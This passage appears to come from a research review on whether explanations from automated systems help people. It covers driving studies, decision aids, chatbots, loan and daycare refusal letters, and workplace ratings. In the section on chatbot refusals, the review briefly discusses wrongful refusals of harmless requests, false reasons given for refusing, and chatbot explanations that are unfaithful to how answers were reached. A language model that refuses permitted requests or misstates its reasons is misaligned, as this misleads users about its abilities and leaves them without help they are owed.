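The groups are also small, including those in newer work. *ELI* (2026), which puts a conversational AI in a simulated car, had 28 volunteers and cites similar studies with 28 to 34. Groups this size can reveal large effects on trust if each person experiences every condition, but they can easily miss a modest change in anxiety or a rise in rare errors.

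Short drives are a more serious problem for studying how people supervise automation. Du's rides included three surprises in less than ten minutes, which gives people a reason to stay alert, whereas hours may pass without a surprise on a real motorway. In Parasuraman's flight simulation, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, which is longer than any of Du's or Omeiza's rides. A message that seems helpful the first few times may become irritating or go unnoticed after several hundred. Interviews with Tesla drivers cover months of use but lack a comparison group.

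The largest gap in these experiments concerns over-reliance and oversight errors. Koo's car braked for the hazards, Du's and Omeiza's cars handled every event safely, and Taylor's avoided a collision even if the driver ignored its request. No driver had to notice a danger that the car had missed and given no warning of. The experiments show that a well-timed explanation can increase trust in a car that works, but not whether someone who has come to expect explanations will still brake when the car gives none.

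## Experiments on explanations from decision aids and chatbots

Experiments on decision aids can test whether people catch a system's mistakes, which the driving experiments did not do. Researchers choose which advice will be wrong and count how often people accept it with and without an explanation. In most of these experiments, explanations either made people more willing to accept advice, right or wrong, or made little difference. They helped people reject wrong advice mainly when the explanation made the advice easy to check or contained a visible flaw. Few of these experiments measured stress, so the results mostly concern trust, over-reliance and accuracy.

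### Learning why an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain and asked them to decide, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students initially assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had heard why the aid might err.

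Students who were told why the decision aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust, so the explanation helped with good aids but did harm with bad ones. People may see an error with a known cause as an exception, but an unexplained one as a sign that the aid is generally incompetent. This could also be why drivers who knew that reflections might stop their car kept trusting it after a malfunction.

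People can know why an aid makes errors without knowing how often it makes them. A student who understands why the aid sometimes reports a soldier who is not there still doesn't know whether this happens on 5% of slides or 40%. To calibrate their trust, students would need to know the error rate or be able to recognise the slides the aid is likely to get wrong.

### Early experiments with machine learning

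Machine-learning systems find patterns in data that even their developers often cannot describe, so researchers built methods for explaining individual predictions. Some methods highlight the words or measurements that most influenced the prediction. Others show similar past cases, or describe a change that would alter the prediction, such as a higher income on a loan application. Researchers hoped these explanations would help users notice when a prediction rested on bad reasons.

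*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who made decisions without AI help, with an AI's prediction, or with both a prediction and an explanation. Seeing a prediction tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanation helped further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not make them reliably better at it.

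In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations in tasks using book reviews, beer reviews and questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) is an exception. Its participants used an AI that recognised activities in videos. The AI's answers alone did not significantly improve their performance, but answers with accurate explanations did. Inaccurate explanations left people worse off than no explanation, a comparison that the experiment on wrong explanations in car videos could not make. The quality of an explanation can therefore matter a great deal, at least when it directs people to something they can see for themselves.

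### Reasons without content

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information, as a placebo pill has no active drug. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when told only that the person had to make copies. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. People seemed to consider the content of the reason only when the favour would inconvenience them.

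A placebic explanation is worded as a reason but gives no information, such as a decision aid's message that an applicant is a high risk because its analysis indicates a high risk. Researchers can use placebic explanations as a control. If they raise trust as much as real explanations do, people are responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which flawed and meaningless explanations increased trust and reliance. In a 2019 experiment with 60 people, Nourani and colleagues found that meaningless explanations can also distort people's view of a system's performance. The survey that describes their work, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), notes that user studies of explanations often produce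 inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the argument assumes that checking always leads to the right decision. If a right decision is worth *V*, the advice is right with probability *p*, and checking takes effort worth *c*, then accepting the advice unchecked is worth *p* × *V* on average and checking it is worth *V* − *c*. Checking therefore pays only if:

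(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*

Suppose a user earns 50 cents for a right decision and the advice is right 80% of the time. Checking the advice then earns an extra 10 cents on average. If the user can only check by redoing the whole task, and would want 15 cents for that effort, it makes sense to accept the advice without checking. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation reduces the effort to the equivalent of 4 cents, but not if the explanation takes as long to work through as the task itself, however accurate it is.

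The researchers tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which exit to choose, and some of its explanations traced the route. Checking whether a traced route runs through a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected how much people over-relied.

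This argument helps explain why the explanations in Bansal's study did not help people reject wrong answers. Highlighted words do not show whether an answer to an exam question follows from the passage, so a careful reader must still work through the passage. In other tasks, no explanation can make the AI's answer easy to check. A lender can read why an AI predicts that a borrower will default, but cannot find out whether the prediction is right until the loan is due.

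It also follows that the more accurate a system is, the easier its explanations must be to check. If the advice in the example is right 99% of the time, checking gains only half a cent on average, so people won't read even an explanation that takes four cents' worth of effort. People decide whether to check based on how accurate they believe the AI is, so anyone who overestimates its accuracy will check too little.

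Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach, which they called "cognitive forcing", by making people decide before seeing the AI's advice, for example, or wait for it. This reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Choosing the design users preferred would therefore have let more errors through.

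### Explanations, sources and contradictions in a chatbot's answers

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants' comments suggested that explanations, sources and contradictions in the answers affected how much people relied on ChatGPT.

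The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 US adults, who answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person saw one response for every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The researchers counted any paragraph of supporting details as an explanation, even if it didn't describe how the model had reached its answer. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants never learned whether they or Theta had been right.

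| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Theta's answer when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted Theta's answer when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers, averaged over both | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask a further question when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

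Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Taken alone, the rise for wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%, could be due to chance, but explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points when sources were present. They also made people more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so people satisfied with a wrong answer may miss a chance to discover the error.

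Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When there was no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when sources were present. Without sources they accepted wrong answers more often, probably because of the choice of questions, since the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Some people who accepted wrong answers would have made the same mistake without Theta, so the percentages overstate over-reliance, but this does not affect the comparison between the columns.

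Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were. The sources were also genuine and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look more credible without helping anyone check it.

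Contradictions in the explanations also helped people catch errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not.

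In this experiment, a contradiction in an explanation was a sign to users that the answer might be wrong. If a developer trains a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate, users lose that sign and may trust the model more. But contradictions are a weak safeguard, because people still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with one. They accepted 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction seems to have cancelled the harm done by an explanation without making people much more alert than they would have been with no explanation. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the subject of the questions may also have affected the result. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

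Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than current chatbots are on most factual questions. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. By the calculation in the worked example, this would raise overall accuracy for any assistant that is right more than 57% of the time. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would be correct 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with sources and an explanation. The explanation would still lead them to accept more of the wrong answers, which matters most when an error could do serious harm.

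### When the evidence is already on the screen

Later work suggests that people check more if they do not have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. They could open two pieces of evidence beside each claim, then either use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest got neither.

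Almost two-thirds of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim. People used 73% of the correct verdicts but 36% of the incorrect ones. Explanations did not reliably change either figure, although people found them helpful. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used 39.5% of incorrect verdicts, compared with 35.5% for those who saw none, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

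Explanations did reduce how often people opened all the evidence, from 83% of the time to 55–57%. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide. Relying on the explanation saves effort if it summarises the evidence correctly, but someone who reads only the explanation will miss any evidence against the verdict that it leaves out.

These participants could also choose to do more research without having to carry it out, so a journalist with a deadline might use more of the doubtful verdicts than they did. The paper's figures on trust are hard to interpret, because people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more across the whole sample but less within each of the three groups.

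### Tests with professionals

Professionals may judge explanations better than online volunteers because they know the task better. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built software that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and suggests changes to individual shifts. Each suggestion came with a short reason, such as reducing overstaffing. Nurses and shift planners generally liked these reasons, but the reasons did not significantly affect how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt.

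Unlike many explanations, these were faithful. The program gives each plan a penalty for staffing problems and broken rules, and the reason named the part of the penalty that the change reduced most. Planners could often see the same problem in the schedule, which may be why the reason changed few decisions. The software showed the uncertainty of each forecast as a range, and this had a clearer effect. It made users less confident, but they often misread it. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not if people have misread the range.

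Explanations seemed more useful in sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals searched overnight recordings for brief disruptions of sleep. They worked alone, with an AI that gave no explanations, or with one that did. They had the AI's help either from the start or only when reviewing their finished work. When the AI helped only at review, explanations improved their identification of individual disruptions by a median of about 30% compared with the AI that gave none.

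The professionals overwhelmingly favoured the explained version, but most preferred help from the start, which was faster. As with Buçinca's designs, the arrangement that made people think for themselves first was not their favourite. The size of the improvement is uncertain because only eight people took part. The researchers also measured accuracy against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so agreeing with the AI may have looked more accurate than it would against an independent standard.

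### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

If explanations make people more willing to accept advice, an aid could show explanations only to people who are too reluctant to accept its advice. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed written cases. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from zero to ten.

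Trust predicted whether people followed the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations are much higher than Patton's average of 0.15, partly because they were calculated from averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between individuals.

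The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer only when trust was below five. At these low levels of trust, people rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, and their final decisions were 10% to 19% more accurate than without explanations. Giving doctors these reasons every time made their decisions less accurate overall. When trust was above eight, the AI instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.

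A ten-second pause before people could decide also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. People also had to wait 15 seconds when the AI argued for its answer, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust, which suggests that the content of the arguments mattered to them.

This method needs an up-to-date measure of trust, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone. Few people at work would rate their trust after every question. The participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, whereas a doctor may not find out for weeks.

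### Averages across experiments

Reviewers have combined these experiments in meta-analyses, which express results as effect sizes so that they can be compared across tasks. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by how much individuals' scores vary. If scores typically vary by ten percentage points, an effect size of 0.09 means a gain of 0.9 points. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

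Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and Haag (2026) found 27 for *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both papers compared advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked a broader question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They compared people using an AI with people alone and with the AI alone, across 106 experiments.

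| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no advice | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
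| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice and very little from the explanation. Even the small gain in Haag's analysis may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 in those with the lowest, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. Explanations that highlighted features, showed similar cases or described what would change the prediction did not differ reliably in how much they helped.

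Explanations could change people's behaviour even if their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Over-reliance, for example, could rise a good deal, as in the worked example. The meta-analyses did not combine results on stress or trust.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

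Feedback may help people develop that knowledge. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's review and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the effect size was 0.30, though the true value could plausibly be zero or negative.

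These figures use the better of the person and the AI as the baseline, not unexplained advice, so they do not measure what explanations add. None of the experiments varied feedback on its own, so other differences between them could account for the pattern. The pattern still fits the finding that Bansal's workers could learn Marvin's errors when they saw the result of every decision. Feedback shows people which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers, and without it they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it seems.

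### Explaining refusals

Chatbots also decline requests, either because they cannot do what the user asks or because their developers do not allow it. In 2024, Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal in two studies that covered both situations. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating, and also less useful and less appropriate. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

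When a chatbot refuses a request, the help it still offers may matter more than the reason it gives. In a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, 480 people judged responses to requests that might be harmful. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's motives for asking made little difference to their reactions.

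These results concern frustration, which is closer to stress than most outcomes in research on decision aids. They do not show whether the refusals were justified. If a chatbot misreads a harmless request and refuses it, a polite reason may calm the user and so make them less likely to rephrase the request or complain. The same problem arises in studies of people judged by automated systems, where the stakes are higher.

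The reason a chatbot gives for not answering should also be true. If its developer has told it not to answer and it tells the user that it is unable to, the user may conclude that the technology can't do the task.

### Whether explanations are faithful

Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them believed to some degree that its explanations described how it reached its answers, especially when it cited sources or worked through a problem in steps. Four people who knew a lot about language models disagreed. One of them pointed out that developers train ChatGPT to produce answers that look like explanations because users find those most useful.

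Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, examines explanations that highlight parts of the input, explanations in ordinary sentences, and chains of thought, which are the steps a model writes out before its answer. Sun judges them by whether they reflect what the model computed, whether people find them understandable, and whether they help people reach their goals. An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another.

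How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Theta's population figures were enough to check the answer about Brazil, whether or not the model had used them. But someone who wants to predict a system's next error needs to know what the system bases its answers on. Suppose a program detects pneumonia partly from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, but its explanation cites a shadow on the lung. A doctor can confirm the shadow and accept a correct diagnosis, but will not foresee that the program may fail on X-rays from another hospital.

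Users cannot reliably tell whether a chatbot's explanation is faithful to how it reached its answer, because they cannot see inside the model. Kim and colleagues note that even developers find this very hard to judge. They cite research in which language models' explanations were often unfaithful and could easily be manipulated to justify incorrect information. Users are therefore better off checking an answer against its sources than judging it by how well the model explains it.

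## Studies of people judged or managed by automated systems

A loan applicant cannot reject a lender's refusal the way the user of a decision aid can reject its advice. A good explanation might make the refusal easier to accept, show the applicant how to succeed next time, or help them prove it was a mistake. These aims can conflict because an applicant who accepts a wrong decision will not challenge it.

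In experiments, people usually see an automated refusal as fairer when the reasons given deal with their own case. A good result tends to matter more than an explanation, and a chance to change the result may too. Hardly any of the experiments measured stress.

### Ways of explaining a refusal

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, asked people in the UK to judge computer decisions about fictional characters. One of these was Sarah, a driver whose insurer recorded how she drove and did not offer her its lowest price. The insurer explained this in one of four ways:

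- It listed how strongly each fact about Sarah, such as her age, counted for or against her.
- It told her what would have changed the result, such as doing no more than 10% of her driving at night.
- It described a similar customer who later had an accident.
- It gave the share of drivers like her who got the lowest price, such as 29% of women.

In one experiment, 325 people judged 12 cases each. Each person saw the same kind of explanation for every case, or none, and the kind made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In another experiment, 65 people saw several lenders or insurers refuse the same person, each with a different kind of explanation. Here, people tended to find the decision least fair when the company described a similar customer, especially compared with when it said what would have changed the result.

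Most applicants get a single letter and have nothing to compare it with, so the larger experiment is closer to everyday life. But its published tests compare the four kinds of explanation only with each other, so they do not show whether any of them was better than no explanation.

Interviews with 19 other people suggest why the comparison with a similar customer did badly. Some objected that one person's later failure did not mean another would fail too. People also wanted to know what they could do differently, and one complained that group statistics offered "no information you can do anything with". People could understand a decision without approving of it. In the larger experiment, the correlation between understanding the process and finding it fair was 0.40.

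### Reasons that fit the case

Public authorities often have to give reasons when they reject a request. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about a refugee's request to move, a child's daycare place and a university application. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

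The daycare letter told a mother that there was no place for her child. Some participants read only this refusal. Others also read either a placebic explanation (that the city followed "the applicable regulations") or the general rule for allocating places. The most detailed letters gave the rule and either the cause of the refusal (the centres she had chosen were full) or what would have changed it (choosing centres further away).

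The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause of the refusal | +0.82 | +1.22 |

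When a decision letter gave no reasons, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points less fair than officials' decisions. When the letter addressed the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. People may therefore object to automated decisions partly because they suspect the computer ignored the details of the case.

The reference to regulations also helped, although it gave the mother nothing she could check. For automated decisions, it achieved about a quarter of the gain from stating the cause. In the daycare case, people preferred the letter stating the cause to the one stating what would have changed the result, perhaps because they felt the second letter blamed the mother for not accepting a longer journey.

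Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, studied people who believed they had applied for something themselves, rather than people judging letters to strangers. They invited 801 paid survey-takers in the UK to apply for a special pool of participants that promised generous pay. The company involved was fictitious and the decisions were random, but applicants learned this only afterwards.

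Some applicants were told that a member of staff would assess them, and others that an algorithm would. Some of the algorithm groups also read that the algorithm would review their demographic details and mindset, and judge their fit using data on past successful applicants. Among rejected applicants, this explanation raised ratings of how well the decision-maker's process was explained by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. It did not reliably change how fair they found the process or the result.

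This does not contradict the German experiment, because the explanation described a general method rather than the applicant's own case. Its effect on the perceived fairness of the process could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.5 points, a range that includes the effect Henning and Langenbach found for a general rule.

The explanation was also false, since no algorithm had assessed anyone. Rejected applicants could not have known this and gave the company credit for the explanation. People outside an organisation are even less able than chatbot users to tell whether an explanation is faithful, because they cannot try the system again with different information.

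For some groups, Ochmann and colleagues also gave the algorithm a human face, the name Emily and a chatty manner. Rejected applicants in these groups rated their personal treatment 0.84 points higher. They did not find the process any fairer, and may have found it slightly less fair.

### How a good result affects fairness ratings

In the same experiment, being accepted affected applicants' ratings much more than receiving an explanation did. Acceptance raised ratings of the result's fairness by about 3.3 points and of the process's fairness by about 1.3. It also added 0.9 points to ratings of how well the decision-maker had explained itself, nearly twice the increase from adding an explanation.

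The same pattern appears in a real setting. For *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 students in 39 university courses who each needed a topic for a presentation or project. The students listed their preferences and then learned their topic. Some were told that the lecturer had allocated the topics and others that an AI had, though the method was always the same. Some were also told that the process was fair.

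Neither message affected how fair the students found the allocation, how much they trusted it, or how satisfied or outraged they were. All these ratings were closely linked to how much students liked their result. But the researchers did not assign good and bad results at random, so distrust of the process may have led some students to judge their topic more harshly. Calling a process fair also doesn't explain it, because it gives no one a way to check the claim.

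*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment by an overlapping team, used descriptions of an AI allocating resources rather than a real allocation. The 929 participants read descriptions that varied in whether the result was good or bad and in how much detail they gave about how the AI worked, with three levels of detail. The result was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the AI. The amount of detail made no overall difference, although its effect varied with the type of task.

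Average fairness ratings are a poor test of whether a system treats people properly. A hiring program that wrongly favours one group may get high ratings from that group. An employer that surveys only successful applicants about its software will hear from the people with the least reason to complain.

Researchers disagree about whether people take bad news better from a person or a machine. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people and uses fairness heuristic theory to explain the results. Participants thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from an AI than from a person, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers reminded them that AI can be biased. An article from a Hong Kong business school (HKUST, 2026), which seems to cover the same experiments, describes a scenario in which participants imagined that a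 colleague had taken credit for their work and that a bonus or promotion depended on the decision. Participants judged favourable decisions to be fair whoever made them.

*Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of consumers. People reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, partly because they found it easier to take personal credit for a person's approval. The difference was smaller when they were rejected.

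The type of decision may explain why these results differ from the German ones. In a dispute between colleagues, a machine's lack of personal feeling is an advantage because a manager might have a favourite. A mother who needs a daycare place may fear that lack of feeling because she wants someone to consider her circumstances. If so, people have no general preference for human or automated decisions, and a company cannot assume that results from one setting will apply to another.

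### Knowing the reason and being able to change the result

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, examined what Thibaut and Walker called control over the outcome. They had 71 people in 23 groups share out snacks and drinks to keep. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm divided them.

Participants first rated the fairness of the result straight after the division. They rated it again after seeing how the algorithm worked and what points and items everyone had. They gave a third rating after they had the chance to try out other divisions, discuss them as a group and change the result. The table shows how fair participants found their own share, on a seven-point scale. The column for everyone is a weighted average of the other two.

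| | Thought it fair at first (44 people) | Thought it less fair at first (27 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the division | 6.50 | 3.56 | 5.38 |
| After the explanation | 5.89 | 4.04 | 5.19 |
| After a chance to change it | 6.48 | 5.22 | 6.00 |

The explanation seems to have disappointed satisfied people and reassured dissatisfied ones. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. The average rating across everyone avoids this problem. It barely changed after the explanation but rose by 0.8 points after people had a chance to change the result.

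Only 22% of the groups changed the original division. Many people tried other divisions, found none clearly better and accepted the original. Others valued the discussion because they could say why they wanted an item and hear other people's reasons. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of control from the effect of discussion. Every group also went through the steps in the same order, so the later ratings may partly reflect the earlier explanation.

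The explanation sometimes lowered ratings for a good reason. For each possible division, the algorithm multiplied together the points each person had placed on the items they would receive, then chose the division with the largest product. Suppose one division is worth 600, 500 and 300 points to three people, and another is worth 400 to each. The products are 90 million and 64 million, so the algorithm picks the unequal division. Someone who believes everyone should gain equally can object to this only after learning how the algorithm works.

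Before the explanation, some people who got their favourite item assumed that everyone else had too. Their ratings fell when they saw that others had done worse. This fits a 1997 finding by van den Bos and colleagues that people rely more on the fairness of a procedure when they do not know what others received.

The explanation also made some people less willing to question the algorithm. Twelve blamed any unfairness on the participants who had entered the points. In one group, a person wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. The group dropped the idea after another member pointed out how far the giver's score would fall. A precise number can make people doubt a sensible objection, even when they can act on it.

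In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied online students who marked each other's work, with an algorithm combining the marks into a grade. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system more if they learned how the algorithm combined the marks, but not if they also saw the original marks and the adjustments. The amount of information did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected.

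Lee and colleagues suggest that explaining the general rules affects people differently from explaining one result in detail, since the details may confirm a person's suspicion that something went wrong. In the German letters, however, details of the case helped more than the rule alone. Those letters gave one clear cause, such as a lack of places, while students may have seen from the raw marks that their classmates disagreed.

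Of these studies, Kizilcec's comes closest to testing uncertainty management theory, which predicts that fair treatment matters most to people who are uncertain about themselves. A student with a surprisingly low grade has reason to doubt their ability. But a low grade is also bad news, and the study did not vary self-doubt separately. The experiments on insurance, daycare, hiring and snacks did not try to make people uncertain about themselves either, so they cannot show whether the theory applies to automated decisions.

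### Fixed rules that workers cannot see

Automation usually requires managers to set rules in advance. This should make decisions more consistent, but workers can plan around a rule only if they know it. Strobel (2025) studied this in *The impact of process automation on performance* with 508 online participants, half playing workers and half playing managers.

Each worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up, as a stand-in for effort. The manager received two points for every point the worker gave up. The worker earned a bonus of 120 points for reaching a threshold set by the manager. In the "automated" version, the manager set the threshold before seeing the worker's effort, and in the other version, after seeing it. Workers did not know the threshold in either case. They chose an effort level for each version before learning which one would count.

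Workers gave up about 11 points less in the automated version, where the manager had to fix the threshold in advance. About 81% of them called the procedure fair, compared with 84% in the other version, and similar shares in both versions expected to get the bonus. However, the yes-or-no question about fairness was crude, and the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

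Workers expected the fixed threshold to be about 11 points lower than the threshold in the other version, which probably explains why they tried less hard. In fact, managers set similar thresholds in both versions. A worker who underestimates the threshold can miss the bonus. If the threshold is 60, a worker who gives up 50 points ends up with 70, while one who gives up 60 ends up with 180, including the bonus.

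The experiment did not test what would happen if the manager announced the threshold. It also used no actual algorithm, so it shows how people respond to an inflexible rule rather than to software.

### Ratings and rankings at work

Freelancers on online platforms face a similar problem for years. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman describes more than three years of interviews and observation on a platform that rated freelancers with an algorithm. The platform kept the criteria secret so that the scores would distinguish better workers from worse ones, since freelancers who know exactly what raises a score can focus on raising it rather than on doing the job well. One person Binns and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about explaining algorithms.

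The freelancers knew that their score affected their chances of work, but not what changed the score. Some experimented with ways to raise it, while others did less on the platform to avoid lowering it. Their response depended on how well they were doing, how much they needed the platform's work, and whether their score had already fallen. People who cut back to protect a score also lose chances to learn what affects it.

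Shagun Jhaver and two colleagues interviewed 15 Airbnb hosts for *Algorithmic Anxiety and Coping Strategies of Airbnb Hosts* (2018). Hosts had to please their guests and also score well with the algorithm that ranked their listings. Some felt anxious because they did not understand how it evaluated them and had little control over it.

Interviews like these can show that uncertainty about an algorithm worries some people, but not how common the worry is. Fifteen hosts are too few to show how common it is, and hosts with strong feelings may be more willing to talk. Their income was also at stake, so they might have worried about bookings under any system. If Airbnb explained its ranking to a randomly chosen half of its hosts, researchers could see whether the explanation reduced anxiety or just gave hosts more to monitor.

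Surveys reach more people but make it harder to separate causes. The American Psychological Association's *Work in America* survey of 2023 found that US workers whose employers monitored them with technology were more likely to feel tense or stressed at work. Monitored jobs may also be lower paid or more tightly scheduled, which could explain some of the stress. Workers can also find constant monitoring stressful even when its rules are clear, so the link does not show that explaining the rules would help.

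### Explanations for removed posts

In 2019, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators or automated tools had removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

A companion study of 32 million Reddit posts found that users who had received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated tools seemed to work about as well as those from human moderators. This suggests that people can learn a forum's rules from a short message, whether a person or a program sends it.

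Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often to users who seem likely to improve, or active communities may have both clearer rules and more explanations. Fewer removals are also not always a good sign. If a tool wrongly removes acceptable posts, users who learn to avoid its mistakes will have fewer removals even though the tool is no more accurate.

### Whether explanations without appeals reduce stress

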